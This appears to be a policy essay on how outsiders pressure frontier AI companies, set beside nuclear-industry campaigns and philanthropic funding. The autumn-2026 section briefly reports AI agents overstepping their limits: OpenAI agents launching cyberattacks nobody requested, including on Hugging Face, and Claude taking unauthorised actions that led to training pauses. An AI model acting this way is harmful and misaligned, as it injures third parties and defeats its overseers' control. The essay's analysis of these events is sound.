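Outsiders may be able to pressure a frontier AI company because its managers can grant many demands on their own. But outsiders gain leverage only if the company would lose something it needs by refusing and a concession from one company lowers the risk from the whole industry.

### What a company loses by refusing

| What the company needs | What an outsider can do | What refusal can cost |
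|---|---|---|
| Staff | Persuade employees and job candidates to prefer safer employers | Skilled people who are hard to replace |
| Customers | Organise a boycott, or ask large buyers to go elsewhere | Sales, and time spent reassuring buyers |
| Investors | Ask funds to sell their shares and banks to refuse loans | Cheap capital |
| Legal approval | Sue, or petition an official who can block the company's plans | Damages, delay or a lost deal |
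| Reputation | Publish ratings and expose broken promises | Trust, and then any of the things above |

Staff are probably the strongest of these channels in AI, because few people can build frontier models and rival companies compete to hire them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves its rivals. Still, the method takes little effort, and a career-advice nonprofit could suggest it to every graduate it talks to.

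### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight public commitments that no law required them to keep. Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked the public record of all 16 companies up to the end of 2024.

Working separately, two researchers scored every company on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

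Companies did well on promises that suited their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that keeps its security methods secret scores the same as one that has none. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did, because the study didn't compare signers with companies that hadn't signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right,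 some of the compliance would have happened without the promise.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which dangers the company tests for, how much risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that level. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework.

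Publishing a safety framework was the easy part of what companies had promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. A bigger problem for campaigners is that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

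Even a vague framework can matter later, because legislators have begun to base reporting rules on these documents. An outside expert who gets a company to write down a precise threshold may therefore help shape a future law.

### Ratings and the retreat from pausing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) aims to create reputational pressure, according to a summary of the index. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, and seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade on existential safety, which includes plans for keeping highly capable AI under control, was a D+.

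If the Future of Life Institute's ratings put strong pressure on companies, grades should be rising. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded in winter 2025, only Meta improved and four did worse. The experts may have graded more strictly, and the companies might have done worse still without the ratings. But the companies that most need pressure seem to respond to it least. The five that returned the institute's survey were the five with the highest grades, although the index gives some credit for answering.

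Ratings may do more good by helping other campaigners. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Kogen, who interviewed companies and civil society groups about a similar index of telecoms and technology firms. Kogen found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic's 2023 framework committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic retreated from this commitment in 2026 with version 3.0 of the framework, and the reviewers asked the company to restore it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

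Some of the new promises apply only if competitors also hold back. This condition is understandable, since a company that stops alone may lose its business without making anyone safer. But it removes most of the promises' value to campaigners, who wanted commitments that would hold under fierce competition. The same four companies had also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

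OpenAI yielded more visibly when the law supported outsiders' demands. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and from 2019 the nonprofit controlled a company that could take money from investors. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn this company into a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, and end the nonprofit's control of it. Investors wanted a simpler structure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could halve a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of 2025.

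State attorneys general are responsible for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI was based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so the attorneys general of both states could try to block its restructuring plan. A coalition of California nonprofits and foundations asked their attorney general to step in. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, academics and others published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, urging both officials to keep the nonprofit in charge. Elon Musk, a co-founder who by then ran a rival company, was also suing OpenAI.

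In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The restructuring went ahead that October with conditions. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who must put its mission before shareholders' interests on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit can also stop the release of a model.

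This is the best evidence that outside pressure can change a major decision at a frontier company, because OpenAI dropped a plan it had announced and named the people it had listened to. It is less clear how much credit the campaigners deserve, since Delaware's attorney general was examining the plan before the April letter appeared. They also won less than they might have hoped, because the nonprofit ended up with about a quarter of the shares, most of its directors also sit on the company's board, and the old cap on investors' profits is gone.

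The campaign also depended on the company's origins as a charity, which gave attorneys general grounds to block its restructuring. Most AI companies were never charities, so those grounds wouldn't apply to them. Investors, who appear on many lists of possible allies, opposed the campaign's goal.

### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, causing widespread alarm, and at the end of November the company announced that it would delay its next model. Events before the resignation make it hard to tell whether protest caused the delay.

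In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks, as Kahn (2026) reported in August. By September 1, Anthropic had paused some of its training because its model Claude had taken unauthorised actions. The company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

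Jacob Coxon resigned a week later, on September 8. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's post had 104 million views by the next day, according to the newsletter *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), though views are a poor measure of how many people were persuaded.

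Within four days, Amodei had published an essay calling for a slowdown. Puel (2026) presented it to French readers on September 12 in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Resignations and public alarm continued into October. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

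Coxon's resignation cannot have caused the pause, which Anthropic had already announced, and it probably didn't prompt the September essay either. On September 2, Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic blog post in which the company promised to say more about pacing "in the coming weeks". The two reasons *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives for Amodei's change of mind are AI's faster progress since the summer and the OpenAI incident, not the resignation.

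The November delay is harder to explain. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights before training began. His statement makes a new accident a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out pressure from staff or the public, since chief executives seldom say that they gave in to a protest. Even without such pressure, the company might have wanted tighter security because a more capable model is more attractive to thieves.

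The evidence for the July statement's influence is better, because Anthropic cited the statement in the blog post and said it would contribute to the effort. But some of Anthropic's senior leaders had also signed the statement, so it partly expressed what they already believed. Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, so comparing the two companies' training plans before and after September would give better evidence of his effect, but companies rarely publish such plans.

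The delay may not have achieved much by itself, whatever caused it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic delays one training run while its other research continues. If public alarm raised the chance of the delay by 20 percentage points (an invented figure), it postponed dangerous capabilities by 0.2 × 2.5 days, or about half a day, on average.

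Counting the days of delay leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of security work could matter far more than the delay itself if it stops a rival or a criminal from stealing the next model. Moving 100 people to alignment could also have effects that outlast the delay.

A less noticeable concession may slow AI more. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this policy throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These results all come from one model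 of a very uncertain process, but they suggest that campaigners could gain by estimating what each demand would achieve before choosing one.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the changes of pace at the end of the summer but told Fortune that the world needed predictable, verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's November delay was also the company's own decision, and the company could end the delay in January whether or not outsiders were satisfied.

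Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from people who worked there or had just left. Donors cannot organise a resignation, but they can pay for legal advice for whistleblowers or research jobs outside the companies. This would make it easier for employees to speak up, whether they stay or leave.

### General Electric leaves the weapons business

Nuclear contractors have faced outside pressure for much longer. The best-known campaign was a boycott of General Electric (GE) by INFACT, a Boston group that had earlier organised against Nestlé over infant formula. INFACT chose GE because it worked on more nuclear weapons systems than any other company. According to INFACT figures in Multinational Monitor's *General Electric* (1988), GE's main nuclear weapons contracts rose from $2.2 billion in 1980 to $6.8 billion in 1986.

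INFACT's boycott of GE began in June 1986. Kathryn Mulvey, INFACT's director, explained its methods in Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001). Four million people stopped buying GE products such as light bulbs and refrigerators, but INFACT put special effort into reducing sales of medical scanners, which cost hospitals millions of dollars each. Doctors and religious orders that owned hospitals told GE's sales staff that they were buying elsewhere because of the company's nuclear weapons work. GE refused to meet INFACT, but its chief executive, Jack Welch, flew to Philadelphia to meet some of the religious orders. In 1992 INFACT's film about GE won an Academy Award.

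That November, GE agreed to sell its aerospace division to Martin Marietta, another defence company, for $3.05 billion. INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott when GE completed its exit in April 1993.

GE gave a different explanation for the sale. In *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi* (Kramer, 1992), Welch said GE only wanted businesses that were first or second in their markets or could get there, and a spokesman acknowledged that the defence industry's prospects had played a part. The Cold War had just ended and military budgets were falling. Mulvey accepts that this mattered but points out that analysts expected GE to win a growing share of the smaller market if it stayed. An analyst quoted in *Martin Marietta Buying GE Aerospace Unit* said that defence companies were responding to the cuts either by leaving or by buying "a bigger part of a shrinking pie", so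 GE's decision to leave was quite ordinary.

Lost sales alone could hardly have persuaded GE to leave nuclear weapons work. Mulvey says INFACT documented at least $75 million in lost medical sales. A later director of the group, in ICAN's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*, put the figure at over $50 million. Even $75 million is only about $11 million a year, when GE's revenue was $60 billion. By Mulvey's account, nuclear weapons still brought in about 4% of revenue shortly before the sale, or about $2.4 billion a year. She thinks the true losses ran into hundreds of millions, and the damage to GE's image may have worried managers more than the lost sales did. The boycott probably made leaving somewhat more attractive, but GE had other good reasons to leave.

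What happened to the weapons work is much clearer. Even Burch (1993), who supported the boycott, wrote in *General Electric on parole* that Martin Marietta had taken over building nuclear components. GE also kept a financial interest in the business it had sold by taking $1 billion of Martin Marietta's preferred stock and two seats on its board.

One of those components was the neutron generator, a device that helps start the chain reaction in a warhead. The government made them at its Pinellas plant in Florida, which GE had run since 1957, according to EECAP, a group that helps nuclear workers with compensation claims. A Martin Marietta subsidiary then ran the plant under an Energy Department contract, according to Martin Marietta Specialty Components' *Pinellas Plant Annual Site Environmental Report for Calendar Year 1993* (1994).

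According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Neutron generator production mission in a national laboratory*, the department had decided by the spring of 1991, more than a year before GE's sale, to close Pinellas and two other plants because it expected a budget shortfall. It moved neutron generator production to Sandia in New Mexico, which had new generators in storage by October 1999. The move paid for itself in less than five years.

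GE's exit therefore changed the supplier but did not reduce the arsenal. The stockpile shrank in those years, but the end of the Cold War explains that better than the change of contractor. The government was the only buyer and decided how many weapons it wanted, so another organisation would do the work as long as the government paid. INFACT had argued that GE helped create this demand through its lobbying. If so, losing GE might have reduced demand a little, but Martin Marietta now had the same reason to lobby.

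The boycott ended with a lasting decision. GE (2020) still stated that it did not make nuclear weapons or parts for them. Companies abandoned their promises to pause AI after a much shorter time. GE had sold the whole division, so reversing the decision would have meant buying or building another one, whereas an AI company can change its framework by publishing a new version.

### Divestment from nuclear weapons

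Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign that the Dutch peace group PAX runs with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, tries to put pressure on nuclear weapon makers by naming the banks and funds that finance them and asking those investors to stop. For a time, the number of institutions with significant exposure to the industry was falling. Muñoz reported in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that it had dropped by a quarter since the treaty banning nuclear weapons came into force in 2021.

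*Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026) reports that the number of institutions investing in nuclear weapon makers has since risen from 260 to 301. These institutions held $709 billion in the shares and bonds of 25 companies, 38% more than in the previous analysis. Higher share prices probably explain some of the increase, and the total greatly overstates the money that goes into nuclear weapons because most of these companies also do other work. But the campaign itself reports growing pressure on investors to support the defence industry. In a survey covered by Bloomberg Government's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost 'Nuclear Exposure'* (2026), 38% of fund managers still barred investment in nuclear weapon makers, though many had loosened their policies in recent years.

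Selling shares has little direct effect on a contractor. When a pension fund sells its stake in Honeywell, another investor buys it, and Honeywell has as much money as before. The share price falls only if so many investors refuse to own the company that the rest demand a discount. New loans and share issues matter more because they give companies money to spend. Banks provided the 25 companies with about $300 billion through such loans and issues over roughly three years, and ten banks accounted for 60% of it. Persuading a few of those ten would have more effect than persuading a hundred small funds, but most of the ten are American and would have to turn down clients that supply their own government.

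Companies also replace one another in the nuclear industry. In 2024, Jacobs Solutions spun off the business involved in running the Nevada nuclear test site, and Amentum took over the work. Muñoz and Snyder replaced Jacobs with Amentum on their list.

AI companies may be more vulnerable to investor pressure than weapons contractors are, because they need huge amounts of new capital for chips and data centres. Investors could hurt them directly by refusing to fund the next round. Such a refusal would be difficult to organise, though, because people who buy shares in frontier AI companies usually want faster growth.

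### When rivals fill the gap

GE's case gives a way to judge campaigns against AI companies:

net reduction in risk = reduction at the target company × (1 − share that rivals replace)

For GE the share was close to one. For AI it depends on what campaigners ask the company to do.

If outside pressure persuades one company to stop building more capable models, its rivals can offset most of the effect. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than a year. If the leading company is three months ahead and stops for a year, the second company reaches the same point three months later, so the frontier is delayed by at most three months. If the second company stops instead, the frontier isn't delayed. Even if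 every American company stopped, the delay might be only 6–12 months, unless Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American work.

Coxon objected to this reasoning because he thought it led researchers to continue work they knew was dangerous. The argument is sound on timing, but it treats every developer as equally dangerous. A company can also make its own models safer, and rivals don't undo that just by continuing their work.

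Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one company halves its risk to 1%, the total falls to 8.7%. The gain would disappear if customers and investors moved to the other four and this raised the risk at each to 2.25%. So a campaigner should prefer demands that drive away few customers, such as better protection of model weights, or demands that every large company has to meet.

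Rivals may also copy a safer company, which would make the replaced share negative. Frameworks spread from Anthropic to at least 11 other companies in just over two years, though much of that was due to the Seoul summit. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, and the White House accord signed later that month encouraged similar steps across the industry. But companies also copy retreats. Four weakened their promises to pause, and some cited their competitors as the reason.

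Campaigners who want a long slowdown will need more than one company to agree. Before the autumn, Anthropic had suggested a coordinated slowdown, loosely modelled on nuclear missile agreements, but only if other leading companies took part and could prove that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that the company meant it. The November delay is slight evidence against his view, since Anthropic did not wait for other companies.

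Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research anyway, partly to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. The employees who signed the July statement knew the problem of competition firsthand and addressed their request to the American government instead of their own employers.

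## How many people and how much money are already at work

The value of one more campaign, grant or researcher also depends on how many a field already has. In 2016 Karnofsky called AI highly neglected, but philanthropists now spend far more on AI safety than on nuclear policy. Whether AI is still the more neglected field depends on whose spending is counted and over how many years.

### Philanthropy for nuclear policy

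Foundations spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, according to the database of peace and security grants that Toma used. MacArthur gave about $15 million of this. In 2022 Toma expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of only $5 million a year, because Longview planned to bring in $10 million. But that money was to come from the Future Fund, which depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed with it. Todd reports that Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to grant in 2023, and that philanthropy for the whole field fell from $50 million a year to $30 million.

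Ruhl's estimate of $32.1 million for 2021 is close to Todd's. But MacArthur still planned to give about $10 million a year until 2023, so its exit can't explain the whole drop unless the estimates define the field differently. The total of $30–35 million a year is therefore approximate, and a few years old.

Newer figures cover only part of the field. In spring 2025, the Carnegie Corporation, Longview, Founders Pledge and the foundation PAX sapiens launched the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*. That is about $5 million a year, and some of it might have reached the field anyway, since Carnegie and Longview already funded nuclear work.

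The consortium chose 12 of nearly 500 applications in its first round. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists awards from $190,000 to $680,000. Nine were below the $500,000 that Axios had reported as the likely minimum. Three projects concern nuclear dangers in space. Two others are close to Ruhl's interest in limiting a war after it starts. One is about crisis channels between nuclear rivals, and the other is about whether deterrence can recover after it fails.

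The consortium awarded $5.4 million and did not fund about $63 million in other promising proposals. That $63 million is roughly what philanthropy gives the entire field in two years. Some of those proposals would probably look weaker on closer inspection, and funders recruiting other donors have a reason to call them promising.

### Philanthropy for AI safety

The figures for AI are more recent. Manifund, a website where donors fund projects that people post, lists the main funders of AI safety. The table shows the sums in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of November 1, with totals added.

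| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million |
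| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1 million | $4 million |
| Total | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

Some of this money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient Giving has given BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes its own grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund. Manifund doesn't think such overlaps change the overall picture, and the amounts it describes, tens of millions of dollars at most, support this.

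The forecasts are a bigger problem. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not only AI. By November its public lists showed $287 million of grants for 2026, and it had announced about $240 million more that was not on them. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising over $130 million in grants, but had not published a list of them by November. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers causes such as animal welfare.

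A more cautious estimate includes the $527 million that Coefficient Giving has listed or announced, $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the $60 million that Astralis said it had mobilised by August, and last year's figures for Longview and Macroscopic. With the other rows unchanged, the total is about $1 billion. Even then, AI safety receives about thirty times as much philanthropic money as nuclear policy.

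AI funders also keep spending more than they planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main round this year but recommended $63 million. Coefficient Giving is looking for people to start new organisations and offers the most successful of them $20 million to more than $200 million to expand. Small applicants still have trouble getting funded. One Manifund programme, grantmaking.ai, had $1 million to give away and funded 33 of 581 applications, or about 6%. That rate is higher than the nuclear consortium's 2.4%, but it is little evidence that AI donors have run out of things to fund.

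### Staff

McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance, advocacy and similar tasks. He listed the organisations he knew of and made an intuitive guess at the headcount of each after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

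The true number is probably higher. A reader pointed out that McAleese's revisions had raised his figures for earlier years, and suggested that the real total might be 50–100% larger because he was still missing people. McAleese replied that part of the change came from simplifying his model by applying each organisation's current headcount to its earlier years. But his figures for the companies do look low. He put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40, and this autumn the company moved more than 100 people into alignment and related work.

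No equally careful count exists for nuclear policy. 80,000 Hours guesses that several hundred people really contribute to decisions about nuclear war, but this excludes people who work full-time on nuclear policy without affecting any decision. MacArthur's last large programme funded 88 organisations, and McAleese's two lists have 116 active entries, with a few organisations on both lists. The two fields may therefore be much closer in number of people than in money.

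AI philanthropy in 2025 came to about $500,000 for each person McAleese counted. If the number of people has grown by a quarter since then, roughly in line with earlier years, the sum expected for 2026 is about $1.3 million per person. Some of the money pays for computing, and company staff don't depend on it, but funding has clearly grown faster than the workforce. Nuclear policy has too little money for its workforce. Todd warned that people with decades of experience would be unable to find jobs, although one of his readers preferred newcomers because the field seemed stuck. A donor may therefore do more good in nuclear policy and a jobseeker more in AI, even if they agree about the risks.

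### What another million dollars adds

An extra $1 million adds about 3% to nuclear philanthropy ($1 million ÷ $32 million) and about 0.05% to AI safety philanthropy ($1 million ÷ $1.85 billion). If returns are logarithmic, and R is the money a field already has, then:

gain from a small gift = scale × tractability × gift ÷ R

AI offers more for the same gift only if its scale times its tractability exceeds that of nuclear policy by more than the ratio of the two budgets:

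$1.85 billion ÷ $32 million ≈ 58

With the cautious total of $1 billion for AI, the ratio is about 31.

A factor of 58 is easy for some donors to reach and nearly impossible for others. Suppose a donor cares only about existential catastrophes, accepts 80,000 Hours' figure of 0.01% for nuclear war and puts the chance for AI at 1%. The scale of the AI problem is then 100 times that of nuclear war, so AI is the better choice even if it is only 0.6 times as tractable. But a donor who mainly wants to prevent mass deaths, and expects both technologies to cause similar numbers, would have to believe that AI is 58 times as tractable as nuclear policy.

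The calculation uses yearly budgets, but the logarithmic formula strictly applies to all the work done so far. In 2024, Todd still thought AI was the more neglected field by that measure.

The difference has shrunk since then, at least for philanthropy. If foundations spent an average of $40 million a year on nuclear issues for forty years, they spent $1.6 billion in total. AI safety donors gave $566 million in 2025 and may give $1.85 billion in 2026, for a two-year total of $2.4 billion. The ratio would then be 1.5 instead of 58. The nuclear total would be higher in today's dollars, but some of the work it funded is now obsolete and many of the experts it trained have retired. The accumulated totals are probably similar, and AI's is growing about fifty times as fast.

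### Whether government money counts

Todd argued for nuclear donations because private funding was small. He noted that the film *Oppenheimer* had a budget of $100 million, more than three times what philanthropists spent in a year on reducing nuclear risk. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, objected that philanthropy is only a small part of total spending, which 80,000 Hours estimates at $1–10 billion a year. Grilo treated those bounds as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a skewed distribution, which gave him an average of $4.04 billion. On that estimate, losing all $47 million of philanthropy would reduce the total by only 1.2%, so MacArthur's exit hardly changes how neglected the field is.

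Todd accepted that a full account should include governments, and said that even then nuclear security would be about as neglected as work on biological risks. But he thought private money deserved separate attention because it can pay for things that governments can't, such as lobbying or policy ideas that shouldn't come from a single national government.

Which count is better depends on the project. Grilo's is better for a donor who pays to remove nuclear material from an insecure site, because governments already do that work on a much larger scale. Todd's is better for a donor who pays experts to criticise a government's war plans, because the government's own budget provides little money for that. Most of the nuclear grants behind the case for leverage are meant to change what governments do, which favours Todd's count.

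Grilo also argued that government money should not be discounted for achieving less per dollar. Donors use neglectedness to estimate how much their money would achieve, so judging the effectiveness of existing spending first is partly circular. This objection applies to 80,000 Hours' own guess of about $1 billion a year, which is adjusted for quality in this way.

Grilo would rather estimate the effect of particular projects directly. Ruhl had calculated that doubling the $32.1 million spent in 2021 would save about 20,700 lives, or one for every $1,550. Grilo calculated that this is about three times as cost-effective as the charities GiveWell recommends. Todd replied that such estimates are useful but less robust, and that someone who spends five years building expertise will then find different projects and different numbers. Ruhl's estimate depends heavily on how much an extra dollar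 lowers the chance of nuclear war, which nobody can measure, so it's unlikely to settle a comparison that the framework leaves open.

If the nuclear total includes governments, the AI total should include both governments and companies. McAleese lists about 110 safety and governance staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and about 135 at the British, European and American government bodies for AI. At an assumed $600,000 each, including computing, they cost about $150 million a year. Nvidia has also promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on AI safety and security, or $50 million a year. Together these add about $200 million a year, bringing the AI total to about $2.05 billion.

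| What counts | Nuclear policy | AI safety | How many times larger AI's scale × tractability must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly philanthropy, AI as forecast | $32 million | $1.85 billion | 58 |
| Yearly philanthropy, cautious AI total | $32 million | $1 billion | 31 |
| Philanthropy accumulated so far | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion | 1.5 |
| All yearly spending, 80,000 Hours' guess | $1 billion | $2.05 billion | 2 |
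| All yearly spending, Grilo's average | $4.04 billion | $2.05 billion | 0.5 |

80,000 Hours' guess implies that another $1 million would add 0.1% to nuclear spending and 0.05% to AI spending. By Grilo's average, however, nuclear policy is the more crowded field, so AI offers more leverage even if its scale times its tractability is only a little over half that of nuclear policy.

The $200 million could easily be too low, because it leaves out most of what companies spend to make their products reliable and secure, which might be billions of dollars. If that spending were $8 billion, the ratio based on 80,000 Hours' guess would rise from 2 to 10. But an analyst who includes it should also include what armed forces spend on keeping their warheads safe, and then both totals would consist mostly of spending by organisations that would do the work anyway.

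Much of the $1.85 billion pays for technical research, so comparing policy work alone would be fairer to AI in one respect. If spending were divided in the same proportions as staff in McAleese's count, about 45% of it, or $840 million, would go to governance and related work, which is still 26 times the nuclear total. Governance's true share is probably smaller, because technical researchers need expensive computing.

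### Money on the other side

People who want stricter rules for AI face a large and growing lobby. *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Many had several clients, and the client was a company or trade group in 82% of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI, Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55.

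The count includes people who mentioned AI once while working for a hospital or a bank, and people who lobbied about data centres or self-driving cars. Most of them have no interest in how a company tests a frontier model. But if a tenth of the 5,016 corporate pairings concerned rules for such models, that would be about 500 pairings, as many as the people McAleese counted in non-technical AI safety work.

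The industry also spends on elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, had together raised more than $200 million by the summer, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million on condition that none of it went to elections.

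Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* described the safety groups as far behind in fundraising. At the end of June, Leading the Future had $31.5 million in hand and Public First's main super PAC had less than $500,000. However, the gap is narrower than it appears in the election filings, because Public First keeps most of its money in a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors and said it had raised $80 million.

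AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, more than twice what philanthropists spend on nuclear policy in a year. The most expensive race was the Democratic congressional primary of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Public First, on the safety side, spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Leading the Future may have gained little by keeping Bores out.

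After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and observers told him that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The most they spent on a close race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results in the close races. A Colorado congressman it opposed lost his seat, but the candidate it supported in Florida's 25th district lost.

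*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. This is weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because cryptocurrency groups spent over $64 million on one of those races, in Ohio. The networks' high success rates in the primaries are also weak evidence. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won, but super PACs often give to likely winners to earn their loyalty.

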